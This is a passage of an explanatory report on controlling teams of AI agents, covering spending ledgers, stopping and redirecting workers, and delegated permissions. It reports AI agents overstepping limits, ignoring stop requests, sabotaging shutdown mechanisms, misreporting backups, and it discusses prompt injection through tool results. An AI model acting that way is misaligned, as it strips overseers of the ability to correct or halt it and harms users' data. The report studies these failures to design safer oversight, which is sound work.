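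The two remaining experiments tested single agents. On 24 tasks that involved writing messages in a crisis, contracts reduced token use by 23% with no measurable loss of quality. One agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its own drafts and never submitted anything. On 50 logic puzzles, agents with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit solved 70%, compared with 86% for agents with moderate reasoning and 90 seconds. The agents with the 30-second limit ran out of time on 26% of the puzzles, so most of their failures came from the deadline rather than from wrong answers. A manager that sets limits too low will therefore end up with unfinished work.

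### What causes overruns in practice

Ye and Tan describe a team of four research agents in which two got stuck in a loop, asking each other for clarification. The loop went unnoticed for eleven days and cost $47,000. This overspending didn't require a race condition, only a repeated exchange with nothing to stop it.

Khan's catalogue suggests that loops like this are more common than races. It draws on public bug reports for 21 agent projects between 2023 and 2026 and contains 63 confirmed overruns. Another 47 entries mostly record missing controls that maintainers acknowledged or users requested. Khan sorted all 110 entries by cause, so the counts below cover more than the confirmed overruns.

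| Main cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| An agent keeps retrying | 27 |
| Costs are miscounted or hard to see | 22 |
| The text sent with each call keeps growing | 13 |
| Stored data multiplies the cost | 13 |
| The framework has no budget control | 12 |
| Work spreads across several agents | 11 |
| The framework silently drops settings meant for the provider | 6 |
| Images and other media inflate the input | 6 |

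One Claude Code user lost $235 in four days to a loop in the feature that shortens long conversations, and a user of another product reported about $2,150 of unintended spending. Khan found no case in which a developer had fixed the fault before at least one user lost money to it.

The catalogue can't show how common overruns are, because Khan searched for projects and reports that mentioned cost problems. The list of causes is also tentative, because a second person who sorted the entries agreed with Khan only moderately on the causes. The two agreed closely on which entries were confirmed bugs and which were requests or maintainers' comments.

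The causes still matter when choosing a control. A ledger that reserves money limits the damage from any of them as long as it counts costs correctly, but a step limit doesn't, because a step that sends a huge file can cost far more than an ordinary one. Khan tested five existing controls on a retry loop with a 2-cent limit, in 30 nearly identical runs each. Three of the controls counted steps or turns, and two added up costs after each call. All five exceeded the limit in every run, while Khan's reserving ledger never did.

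### Fast counts and exact counts

The clinic's workers may run on different machines, so the ledger has to be somewhere they can all reach. In the first test of TokenOps, a cost-control system from Microsoft, a research agent and a summarising agent ran as separate processes with a joint limit of $2. Each process kept its own count, starting from zero, so together they could have spent $4 while every check passed. Microsoft fixed this by moving the count into a ledger that both processes read and write.

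Reading a ledger on another machine takes time, so TokenOps offers two ways to check the total. By default, the harness reads a local copy before each call and sends the true cost to the ledger right afterwards. This adds almost no delay, but the local copy can be out of date. In the strict mode, the harness reads the central ledger before every call, which requires a network round trip. Microsoft doesn't report how long the round trip takes.

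Because the faster check reads a local copy, k in the earlier bound has to include every call whose cost hasn't yet reached that copy, even if the call has finished. With a one-second lag, ten cheap calls a minute would add little overspend, but 50 parallel helpers making expensive calls could exceed the budget by a lot. The strict mode reduces the possible overspend but may not eliminate it. Microsoft describes the check as a read followed by a comparison, and unless the same step also reserves the money, two workers can still read the same balance before either is charged.

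A sensible compromise would be to use the fast check while total spending is far below the limit and switch to strict reservations near it. With a 100-dollar limit, a count that is off by a few dollars doesn't matter when the team has spent 20 dollars, but it could let the team overspend once the total reaches 94.

To avoid reaching the limit, TokenOps also switches the agent to a cheaper model at about 80% of the budget and adds an instruction to answer from the information it already has. If the next call could exceed the remaining budget, TokenOps shortens the permitted output or stops the run. After stopping a run, it blocks every later call until a person resumes the run.

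In 27 trials, TokenOps reduced the average cost of a run from 6.8 to 1.4 cents, and the share of runs that finished within the limit rose from 67% to 96%. Microsoft tested its own system and compared it only with having no controls. The results also leave out whether the answers were correct, so some of the saving may have come from worse answers.

Microsoft's other argument for TokenOps is that many existing tools set a budget for each access key, the credential a provider uses to identify a customer. The clinic's mixed team has agents from four makers, so it has at least four keys. Four budgets of 100 dollars would allow 400 dollars of spending, and four of 25 dollars would amount to fixed quotas. To enforce a single limit of 100 dollars, the clinic needs a ledger that all four workers' calls pass through and that converts each maker's prices into dollars.

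### What a spending limit does not bound

A ledger that holds the team to 100 dollars doesn't prevent serious mistakes. Deleting a clinic's appointments or sending an email that reveals a patient's diagnosis costs a fraction of a cent. The harm a worker can do per dollar has no fixed limit, so a manager shouldn't treat a small budget as a safeguard for a worker with access to valuable data. The budget does slow harm that takes many paid calls, such as sending thousands of messages through a metered service.

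Some costs never pass through the meter. If D signs the clinic up for a calendar service that is free this month and 40 dollars a month after that, the ledger records nothing today. It also leaves out staff time spent repairing bad work. The harness can cover some of these cases by requiring approval before a worker accepts any payment terms, but someone has to anticipate them.

A strict limit can also leave work in a worse state than if it had never started. Suppose A is moving the clinic's appointments to a new database and the money runs out after half of them. The harness correctly refuses the next call, and the clinic now has two incomplete databases. Microsoft makes TokenOps steer runs before stopping them, partly because stopping a legitimate run can itself cause an outage.

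The manager can reduce this risk by having A reserve enough for the whole move, including the cost of undoing it, before it moves the first appointment. Ye and Tan's reserve could pay for clean-up and a final report if the harness doesn't release it for ordinary work. Otherwise, a ledger that processes requests in order of arrival may allocate the last few dollars to D's research while A is halfway through the move.

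## Redirecting and stopping a running worker

A ledger stops a team that has run out of money. A manager will often want to step in much earlier, to pause a worker that is going wrong or change its task. The manager can send a steering message and rely on the worker to act on it, or have the harness block the work.

### From message to action

Suppose the clinic's manager writes to worker B, telling it to stop using a calendar service because the service's terms don't allow medical bookings. The harness first has to deliver the message by including it in the text that B's model receives. B then has to notice the message, which means treating it as an instruction and not as background text, and accept it by giving it priority over the work already under way. Finally, B has to carry it out by stopping its tool calls to the service.

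The manager can verify from the harness's log when the harness delivered the message, and from the action record whether the calls stopped. For the steps in between, the manager has only what B writes. A reply from B is evidence that B noticed the message, but not that B accepted it.

A message may not reach an agent even when the software reports it as sent. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied teams in which each agent acts for a different person. In one test, the agents put together a shared food order or booking, and one person had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Across four models, somebody had sent this request to the agent that placed the order in 94–99% of completed team runs. But the request had reached that agent's model before it placed the order in only 47–67% of those runs. The order honoured the request 56–68% of the time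 when the model had received it, and 19–36% when it hadn't.

Paliskara and colleagues then added a software check that blocked the checkout until the agent had read all its pending messages. They reran failed team runs with two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. With the check, 73.1% of the Opus 5 runs and 62.3% of the Sonnet 5 runs honoured the request, compared with 45.5% and 30.3% in reruns without it. An agent can still ignore a request it has read, which probably explains some of the remaining failures.

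### Where a message can enter the loop

A model reads new text only when the harness sends its next input, so a steering message can't take effect until then unless the harness acts on its own.

| Where the message enters | What the harness can guarantee | Work in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Between turns, as a message | Delivery | Calls that are already running finish first |
| Inside a tool result | Delivery, mixed in with data | The call that produced the result has finished |
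| As a refusal of a tool call | Delivery, and the refused call doesn't run | Earlier changes stay in place |
| As a hard stop | No further calls from that worker's loop | Changes may be half finished, and programs the worker started may keep running |

If B requests four tool calls at once, a message delivered between turns reaches it only after all four have run. A harness can shorten this delay by checking for new messages before each call and, if it finds one, cancelling the calls that haven't started.

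Putting a steering message inside a tool result is risky because attackers also plant instructions there. A worker that ignores "stop now" at the bottom of a web page may be behaving as its developer intended, so the manager's messages need a channel that outsiders can't write to.

Refusing a call suits a narrow instruction like the one about the calendar service. The harness refuses B's next call to the service and returns the manager's explanation as the result. B reads the explanation when it tries to use the service, and the call fails whether or not B agrees with it. B can continue the rest of its work.

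### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, lost control of OpenClaw, an agent that was sorting her email. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she had told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to." The agent had done well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but after she connected it to her larger, real inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but Huang writes that the agent kept going until Yue terminated the process by hand on the computer running it.

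The original instruction failed because the agent no longer had it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent lost it during compaction, when a harness replaces a long conversation with a shorter version to make room in the model's input. The weeks of good behaviour were poor evidence because a small inbox may never fill that input, in which case the trial wouldn't have shown what happens after compaction.

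It is less clear why the stop commands failed. From a phone, a command still waiting in a queue looks the same as one the model has received but not followed. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) reports that the agent apologised afterwards and promised that it wouldn't happen again. That promise is no more reliable than the first instruction, because the harness can drop it from the conversation in the same way. If the harness had blocked all deletions until Yue approved them, it would have prevented the unapproved ones even with her instruction missing from the conversation.

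### Requests not to start

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measures how often agents disobey the Recuse Signal, a line of text in a fixed format that a server adds to its normal output. Nothing happens to an agent that ignores the signal, just as with robots.txt, the file in which website owners list the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. The signal has four forms: "deny" tells agents to leave, "throttle" to slow down, "warn" to proceed but take note, and "halt" to stop work they have already begun.

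In a small first experiment, agents had to log in to a server and report how much disk space was free. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each completed the task in all five trials when the server displayed no signal. When it displayed "deny" at login, both withdrew every time, as did Anthropic's Claude Code in two trials. When Munirathinam added to the prompt that the server's owner had authorised the check, GPT-4o went ahead in four of five trials, while GPT-4o-mini and Claude Code still withdrew.

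GPT-4o's choice may well have been right if the owner had given permission. A manager faces the same ambiguity when it sends a worker to a server whose notice contradicts the assignment. Some workers will follow the manager and others the notice, so the manager should find out which a worker will do before relying on it.

A larger experiment gave each of five models 20 trials with each access signal. The four models that engaged with the task properly withdrew after "deny" in 55% to 100% of trials, depending on the model. The fifth, Llama 3.3 70B, mostly produced garbled output without registering the notice. In the three trials where it registered the notice, it went ahead.

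Agents distinguished "deny" from the milder signals and never withdrew unnecessarily. But they ran about as many commands after "throttle" as without any signal, and none of them passed a "warn" on to the operator in 100 trials. A manager that wants a worker to reduce its load on a server should therefore limit the call rate in the harness.

### Requests to stop midway

In the "halt" experiment, agents checked a server's health by running several harmless commands and then writing a summary. After its first or second command, each agent received a notice to run no more commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator. The notice came at the end of a command's output in half of the trials and as a message in the conversation in the rest.

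GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never stopped in 40 trials. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was most of the remaining work. Sending the notice as a message instead of putting it in the command output got them to acknowledge it, but not to stop. They mentioned it in all 20 message trials, typically after finishing the job and sometimes with an apology, and in none of the 20 command-output trials.

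Munirathinam later repeated the command-output version with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which stopped in 16 of 20 trials, and with GPT-4o-mini, which again never stopped. The table combines the experiments on the real server.

| Model | Withdrew when told not to start | Stopped when told to stop midway |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
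| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

GPT-4o-mini always obeyed before starting and never obeyed midway, while Gemini did better midway than at the start. A manager that tests whether a worker will refuse a forbidden job therefore learns little about whether it can interrupt that worker later.

Munirathinam attributes the failures to the models' drive to finish their tasks. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. Only a few read-only commands remained, so an agent might have judged that finishing them could do no harm. The study doesn't test whether the same models would stop more readily in the middle of deleting files.

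### Stops by the harness

Munirathinam also built a harness that enforced the "halt" notice. It scanned each tool result for the notice and, on finding it, ended the loop before the model could take another turn. Each of six models did a simulated task in 20 trials with this harness and 20 in which the model had to stop on its own after seeing the notice.

The harness stopped the worker in all 120 trials. When the workers decided for themselves, they stopped in 28 of 120 trials. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its trials, and the other five models stopped in 8 of 100. In 60 further trials without a notice, the harness never stopped a worker by mistake.

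As Munirathinam points out, the design guarantees the 120 out of 120 figure. Once the notice appears in a tool result, the code ends the loop, and the model has no part in the decision. The trials confirm that the code handles the ways six different models request tool calls, including several calls at once, but they don't measure the models' willingness to stop.

In this design, the harness reacts to text in tool results, so anyone who can put that text on a web page could stop a worker that reads the page. Before the clinic uses it, the design should be changed so that the manager issues hard stops as direct commands to the harness.

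### Evidence from newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the newest model, Claude Sonnet 5, was tested only on the simulated task, where it stopped on request in at most 5 of 20 trials.

Tests of more recent models mostly concern limits set at the start of a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. However, Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra carried out simulated attacks on software suppliers in 29.2% of runs by the UK's AI Security Institute, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs Astra reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead anyway, for example because it believed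 the action was harmless.

The institute also tested Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and it noted that Astra may have behaved differently if it recognised the simulation. Still, in these runs a model from late 2026 detected a limit and did not comply with it, as GPT-4o-mini did with a halt. A zero on one developer's test evidently doesn't predict the result in every other situation.

Munirathinam cites a 2025 study by Schlatter and colleagues in which several models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task. They did this in up to 97% of runs, even with explicit instructions to allow the shutdown.

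OpenAI dropped the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was worse at staying within its authorised scope and at explaining what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months later. The dropped model had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems said it is difficult to balance this persistence against staying within scope. A manager that chooses workers for their persistence may similarly find them harder to interrupt.

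### Changing the goal

A worker has to do more to change goals than to stop. Stopping only requires B to do nothing further, and the harness can enforce that without B's cooperation. But if the manager wants B to switch to another calendar service, B has to work out which pages depend on the old one, what it can keep and what it must redo. The harness can block the old service, but it can't make B connect the new one.

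In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents handle such changes. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, uses 165 tasks on copies of websites such as an online shop, a map and a discussion forum. They rewrote each task as an opening request and a later message, which together mean the same as the original. The message adds a requirement, corrects a mistake or withdraws a detail. It arrives after the agent has worked on the opening request for 60% of the steps it would normally take. People checked that every message was necessary for solving the task.

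When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of the tasks within 10 further actions and 55% within 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 44% within 30 actions, and the weakest of the six models reached about 23%. Most successes came within the first 10 actions, and an agent that hadn't adapted by then seldom did later. That makes 10 actions a reasonable point for a manager to check on a redirected worker.

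Zou and colleagues also ran the tasks without the messages to see whether agents were using them. When the message added a requirement, Opus 4.5 succeeded on 70 tasks only with the message, on 21 either way and on one only without it. It failed the other 73 both times. When the message was a correction, most models completed almost no tasks without it. Messages that withdrew a detail made less difference, because an agent could often satisfy the final request while still following the stricter original.

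The comparison doesn't show how much harm the interruption did, because the agents didn't also attempt each task with the full request from the start. Some of the 73 failures may have happened simply because the tasks were hard. Zou and colleagues also designed the messages not to invalidate finished work, so telling B to drop a service that half of the website depends on would probably be harder than anything in the benchmark.

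Redirecting a worker also costs money. An added requirement hardly changed the number of actions, but it made Claude Haiku 4.5 write about 1,700 more tokens per task on average, and about 2,600 more on tasks it failed both with and without the requirement. Opus 4.5 wrote only about 140 more on average. A worker can therefore use many extra tokens on an instruction it never carries out.

### Team leads with and without control of the tools

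In all these tests, the person or agent giving the instruction could exert authority only by sending messages. A harness can also give a manager authority through permissions, by letting only the manager use the tools that change the work. Paliskara and colleagues tried both kinds of authority.

In their test, 4, 8 or 16 researchers each have an agent that looks after a queue of overnight computing jobs. The jobs share a budget that can't cover them all. In one scenario, four researchers' jobs need 288 million tokens, and the budget is 100 million. Any agent can resize or cancel any job, including other people's. The score is the value of the jobs finished by morning, as a percentage of the value under the best possible plan.

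Leaderless teams scored 30% with Claude Opus 5 and 12% with Claude Sonnet 5, averaged over all scenarios. A single coordinator that served all the researchers scored 64% with Opus 5 and 32% with Sonnet 5. Part of the problem was that many agents never acted on the jobs. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents did so in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of 16.

Paliskara and colleagues then added a lead with no jobs of its own. In some teams the lead only advised, and the researchers told the agents to go along with its decisions. In others, only the lead could change jobs, while the agents could look at the cluster and send messages. Teams with either kind of lead beat leaderless teams at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs strictly by value, both kinds of team beat the single coordinator in teams of 4 and 8, but not in every case in teams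 of 16.

The comparison with the coordinator makes the leads look somewhat better than they are, because all of them had instructions to put the budget where it would do the most good, while the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone." The comparison with leaderless teams is more informative about authority. Teams with a lead that only advised still did at least 13 points better than leaderless teams, so messages alone can be enough to steer a team.

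The conditions favoured messages, though. Each agent's own user had told it that the lead was in charge. The experiment also used only Claude models, which seldom interfered with other agents' jobs in the leaderless teams. Opus 5 never cancelled or shrank another agent's job without agreement, and Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run. The GPT and Qwen models did so between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, but Paliskara and colleagues didn't give those teams a lead. Any agent on the advised teams could alter jobs, so some of the benefit may have come from changes the leads made themselves.

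Giving the lead sole control would prevent those takeovers whatever the model, which is a reason to prefer it on a mixed team even if the average score is no higher. The score wouldn't reveal the takeovers, because runs with them usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them.

Sole control of a tool doesn't give the lead the information it needs to use that tool well. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed runs with only a lead allowed to place the shared food orders and bookings. The agents honoured the special request in 47.4% of the Opus 5 reruns and 29.4% of the Sonnet 5 reruns. These rates are about the same as those from rerunning with no change, and far below those with the check for unread messages.

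A lead can even make things worse. In another test, four agents each tried to get a software fix approved before a deadline, but the testing machine could not test every fix in time. The percentages are again shares of the best possible result and come from the hardest of three scenarios.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderless team | 65% | 55% |
| Lead with no guidance | 38% | 44% |
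| Lead and team given the priority order, with the last fix dropped | 95% | 96% |
| Single coordinator | 79% | 79% |

The agents kept their own tools in all the team arrangements, so the improvement came from the content of the messages. Opus 5 agents that knew the priority order reached 97% even without a lead. The arrangements with a known order had only about five runs each, so small differences between them mean little.

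Instructions also worked well in a simulated clinic where each patient had an agent. The appointment calendar was full, so booking an urgent patient meant moving somebody else. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call. With these instructions, both teams overtook the single coordinator. The urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked the displaced patient in 95.3% of cases for Opus 5, up from 70.5%, and in 91.8% for Sonnet 5, up from 65.3%.

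So a manager can do a lot with messages when its workers are willing but lack direction. Permissions are worth the trouble where one worker's refusal would do serious damage, such as when that worker controls the clinic's live database.

### How fast and how far a hard stop reaches

A hard stop removes the worker's choice, but someone or something still has to trigger it. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access reached a public chatbot during training. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. An agent can make many tool calls in that time. A manager can shorten the gap by letting the monitor stop the work itself, though some of those stops will be false alarms. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists monitoring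 that can stop potentially unauthorised activity among the company's safeguards.

Stopping a worker also requires stopping everything it started. If the manager ends D's loop, D's helpers and any program it left in the background may keep running. Shutting down the machine stops those, but D may already have scheduled a mailing with an outside service. Withdrawing the clinic's password for that service blocks new requests but may not cancel the mailing. The harness therefore needs a list of what each worker has started and where, which it can build from the action record.

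Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that the law has paid too little attention to stopping AI agents. Anyone may stop an escalator by pressing one button, but control of AI agents is spread over many parties, and a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Perez therefore treats stopping as an institutional practice that requires deciding who may stop what, and on what evidence. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state, but it rarely specifies what counts as safe. Of 40 legal and policy documents that Perez surveyed, seven contain binding requirements to stop, and none fully covers how to coordinate the stop, what to preserve or when to resume.

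### Half-finished work and rollback

Stopping a worker can itself cause damage. Perez notes that an escalator that halts suddenly can injure its riders. If the manager stops A halfway through its database move, the clinic is no better off than if the money had run out at that point.

The Recuse Signal's rules let an agent that receives "halt" take the minimal step needed to leave things in a safe state, but the agent may not continue just because its task is incomplete. The worker decides what counts as minimal, though a harness can narrow that choice by permitting only a short list of clean-up actions for, say, one minute, and then ending the run. If the manager suspects that the worker is hostile, it should end the run immediately, with no time for clean-up.

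It is safer to arrange the work so that a stop does little harm at any point. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the state before a change, and a rollback restores it. For A's database move, the steps could be:

1. The harness saves a copy of the old database and tests that it can restore it.
2. A fills the new database while patients keep booking in the old one.
3. A program compares the two and copies over any bookings made in the meantime.
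4. The harness briefly pauses bookings, repeats the comparison and switches the website to the new database.

If the manager stops A before the switch, the old database still works, and the next worker can delete the new one and start again. The test in the first step matters because a worker can be wrong about recovery, as Replit's agent was, and might claim a backup exists when it doesn't.

Rollback is more complicated on a team because restoring the whole project to its state before B's mistake also discards whatever A and E have done since. If each worker has a separate copy of the project, called a branch, the manager can discard only B's changes, as long as nobody has merged them into the shared version.

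Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, and refunding a payment doesn't undo an overdraft it has already caused. The manager can only stop such actions beforehand, by having the harness hold them for approval. A manager should also be able to pause work without discarding it. On the computing cluster in Paliskara and colleagues' test, cancelling a job loses all its progress and doesn't recover the tokens it used, whereas setting its number of workers to zero only pauses it.

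Stopping a worker also leaves its task unfinished. After the manager stops B and removes its changes, the clinic still has no booking page. The manager has to give the task back to B with clearer instructions or to a new worker with a list of what is and isn't finished, and that worker has to notice the instructions, accept them and carry them out. Stopping can't help with workers that do too little, either. In 96% of the runs with GPT-5.6-terra's teams of 16 on the computing cluster, no agent tried to change anything in the last third of the run.

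## Teams whose members differ, change and delegate further

A manager that needs to stop a single worker can rely on tests of that worker's model, if anyone has run them. Stopping a whole team requires every worker to obey, including recent additions and any agents to which the workers have delegated tasks.

### One request to four different models

Suppose the clinic's four workers obey a request at rates of 100%, 100%, 75% and 55%, the rates at which four models withdrew from a server in Munirathinam's tests. If each worker's choice is independent of the others', the chance that all four obey is

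1.00 × 1.00 × 0.75 × 0.55 ≈ 0.41

The average worker obeys 82.5% of the time, but most requests to the whole team are disobeyed by at least one worker. If the manager makes five such requests and the outcomes are independent, the chance that everyone obeys all five is about 1%.

The workers' failures may be linked, for example if an ambiguous message confuses both of the less reliable workers. The chance that all four obey rises to 0.55 if those two workers' failures overlap as much as possible, and falls to 0.30 if they never coincide. Whatever the overlap, all four can't obey more often than the least obedient worker does.

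A team of identical models can fail all at once. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that one flaw in an agent's specification can repeat in every copy that runs from it. Four copies of the 75% model might all obey three requests out of four and all ignore the fourth. The manager would then get full obedience more often than from the mixed team, but no worker would obey when a request fails. Mixing models helps when the manager needs only one worker to react, for example to notice a leak of patient data, but hurts when the manager needs all of them to.

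The rates are also uncertain, because each comes from only 20 trials. A model that obeyed 20 times out of 20 could have a true rate as low as about 86%. If both workers that obeyed every time had that lower rate, the team's chance would drop from 0.41 to about 0.31.

### Old evidence about a new worker

Suppose C was the worker with the 55% rate, and the manager replaces it with E, which nobody has tested. The chance that all four workers obey is now 0.75 times E's unknown rate, so it could be anything from 0 to 0.75. To be 95% confident that E obeys at least 99% of the time, the manager would need to see it obey 299 test requests in a row.

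The count restarts when E's maker updates the model. Updates don't reliably make a model more trustworthy, as GPT-5's mixed results in tests by Guo and colleagues showed.

A stop enforced by the harness works on E as it did on C if E can act only through that harness. If E's maker hosts it as a service with its own browser, E could send an email from that browser without the call reaching the clinic's harness. Before E starts, the manager should therefore find out every way E can act.

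### How E joins the team

The harness first needs to know which worker is making each call. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity with four parts: a cryptographic key, a fingerprint of the model, a profile of the agent's observed behaviour, and a signed link to the person responsible for it. Worker E signs its requests with the key, so no other worker can pass itself off as E. The key doesn't show which model E runs on. The fingerprint does, but all agents running the same release share it, so it can't distinguish E from the others.

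The behavioural profile is meant to reveal when someone has swapped the model but kept the key. In one example, an agent's documented response time is at most 200 milliseconds, but its measured time over 30 days is 220. The mismatch raises a flag, although Ramil and colleagues note that an overloaded machine could also cause it. A substitute model with a similar speed and refusal rate might not raise a flag. Their design also doesn't use the special hardware that can prove which software a machine is running, so if E's maker runs E on its own servers, the clinic has to trust the fingerprint the maker reports.

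Even so, a record of E's model version, settings and owner is worth keeping, because it lets the manager notice when one of them changes and earlier tests of E may no longer apply.

The next decision is how much to let E do. A good record elsewhere may mean little, because an agent can build a reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how agents should hand work to each other, makes this point. It suggests strict initial limits for agents that have little trust, such as a cap on the value of each transaction, and more freedom for those with a strong record.

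*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) does this with a permission system that gives each worker a trust score between 0 and 1, starting at 0.8. Each normal outcome raises the score by 1% of its distance from 1, and each anomaly, such as a refused request, cuts it by 30%. Three anomalies in a row lower a new worker's score to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27. The worker loses permission to make changes after the second anomaly and all its permissions after the third.

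Under this formula, a worker that falls from 0.8 to 0.56 needs 79 normal outcomes to recover. In the sample policy for a bank, an agent needs a score of at least 0.8 to send money. A new worker that nobody has observed would qualify at once, while an established worker could drop below 0.8 after one recent mistake. The clinic would do better to start E at a lower score. It should also tie each score to an owner, or a worker with a bad score could leave and return under a new key.

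E should then receive its own permissions. If the manager gives E the password that C was using, the harness can't distinguish the two in its log or shut out one without the other. E needs to run tests, edit test files and read the server code, but it doesn't need access to the live database.

### Handover and reassignment

E also has to learn where C left off. In Lyu and colleagues' system, each agent keeps a notes file, which the software adds to the agent's input on every run. E could inherit C's notes, but they are C's account of the work. If they left out a deleted test, they would mislead E just as C's report misled the manager.

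Managers in that system can show a worker all of the team's open issues, a selection or none, with none meant for independent checks. The clinic's manager could have E review the tests without C's notes and give E the notes afterwards. Lyu and colleagues also keep a worker's tool permissions in the same file where the worker records conventions and pitfalls for later runs. A harness that copies this layout has to let the worker edit its notes but not its permissions.

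Suppose agent E finishes testing and the manager moves it to the server code. The harness should withdraw E's old permissions before granting new ones, because two permissions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. An AgentCap policy can list groups of permissions that no agent may hold together, such as access to sensitive data and a channel to the outside. In a test scenario with two forbidden combinations, AgentCap blocked both.

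The rule seems to cover only permissions held at the same time. If E reads patient records and gets email access after its permission to read them has expired, the records may still be in its input. The manager can avoid this by starting E in a new session with an empty input, or the harness can track what E has read, as FORGE does.

### Removing C

Tomašev and colleagues list reasons to replace a worker partway through a task, including slow progress, overspending, a failed check and failure to respond. They would automate the replacement only when the damage is reversible. In a critical task with irreversible effects, they would stop the work or call in a person. They also warn that a task can be passed back and forth between barely qualified workers, and suggest a waiting period before it is reassigned again.

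Taking C off the team's list doesn't cancel what C holds. Before E starts, the manager or the harness should:

1. Stop C's loop and the loops of any helpers it has hired.
2. Cancel C's permissions and every permission that C passed on.
3. Change any password or access key that C has seen, since a copy works for whoever has it.
4. Close C's account in the ledger and move only the unspent part to E.
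5. Use the action record to find jobs that C scheduled and accounts it opened with outside services, and cancel them.

Cancellation affects only later calls. If C sent a helper a copy of the appointment data, the helper still has it, so the manager has to find and delete that copy separately.

### Permissions that shrink along a chain

The manager may never deal with E's helpers directly, but AgentCap limits what they can receive. Its permissions are tokens, pieces of signed data that specify who may use them, for what action, on what resource and for what stated purpose. A token also has an expiry time and a budget, which counts calls rather than dollars. When an agent passes a token on, the new one must satisfy

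a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

where a is the action, r the resource, b the number of calls, e the expiry time and d the number of further times that agents can pass the token on. The marks denote the new token's values. Suppose E hires a helper F, which hires a helper G:

| Holder | Action and resource | Calls | Expires | Further handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Run tests on the practice server | 40 | 12:00 | 2 |
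| F | Run tests on the practice server | 15 | 11:00 | 1 |
| G | Run tests on the practice server | 5 | 10:30 | 0 |

G can't pass its token to anyone. If F tries to give G 20 calls or a token for the live server, AgentCap rejects the request.

Every call goes through a gateway, a program between the agents and their tools. When G makes a call, the gateway starts with G's token and works up through F's to E's. At each level it checks the signature, the limits and whether anyone has cancelled the token. If the manager cancels E's token, G's next call fails, even if the manager doesn't know G exists. Checking a three-level chain took a median of 0.15 milliseconds.

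The rule compares each token only with the one it came from. E could give 40 calls each to three helpers, and each helper could give 40 each to three more. The 13 agents could then make 520 calls in total. To limit the whole branch to 40 calls, the gateway would have to count each call against every token above it, or apply the conservation law that Ye and Tan use for budgets. The clinic still needs its ledger to limit what the calls cost.

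AgentCap also requires the action and resource to stay exactly the same when an agent delegates a permission, so E can't cut "all tests" down to "the login tests" when it hires F. Tomašev and colleagues want a helper to get only the part of a permission that its task requires. To do that with AgentCap, the manager has to arrange a separate, narrower token in advance.

AgentCap rejected all nine of Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's attempts to expand delegated permissions or reuse them in unrelated sessions. Their larger tests used single agents facing planted instructions. Across AgentDojo's 949 attack cases, AgentCap cut the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% for GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero for GPT-5.4. It does this partly by checking where sensitive details come from. For example, it refuses a payment if the recipient's name appears only in a document from an untrusted source, even when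 the agent is allowed to make payments.

The share of ordinary tasks the agents completed also fell, by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each test once, and they wrote the policies with access to the benchmark's task descriptions. A clinic that must write a policy before it knows every task would probably block more legitimate work.

### What popular frameworks provide

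Most developers build agent teams with existing frameworks. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examined what four widely used products enforce by default. Dantuluri and Sundi assumed that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and asked whether the agent could still exceed the authority it had been given. From this they derived eight requirements.

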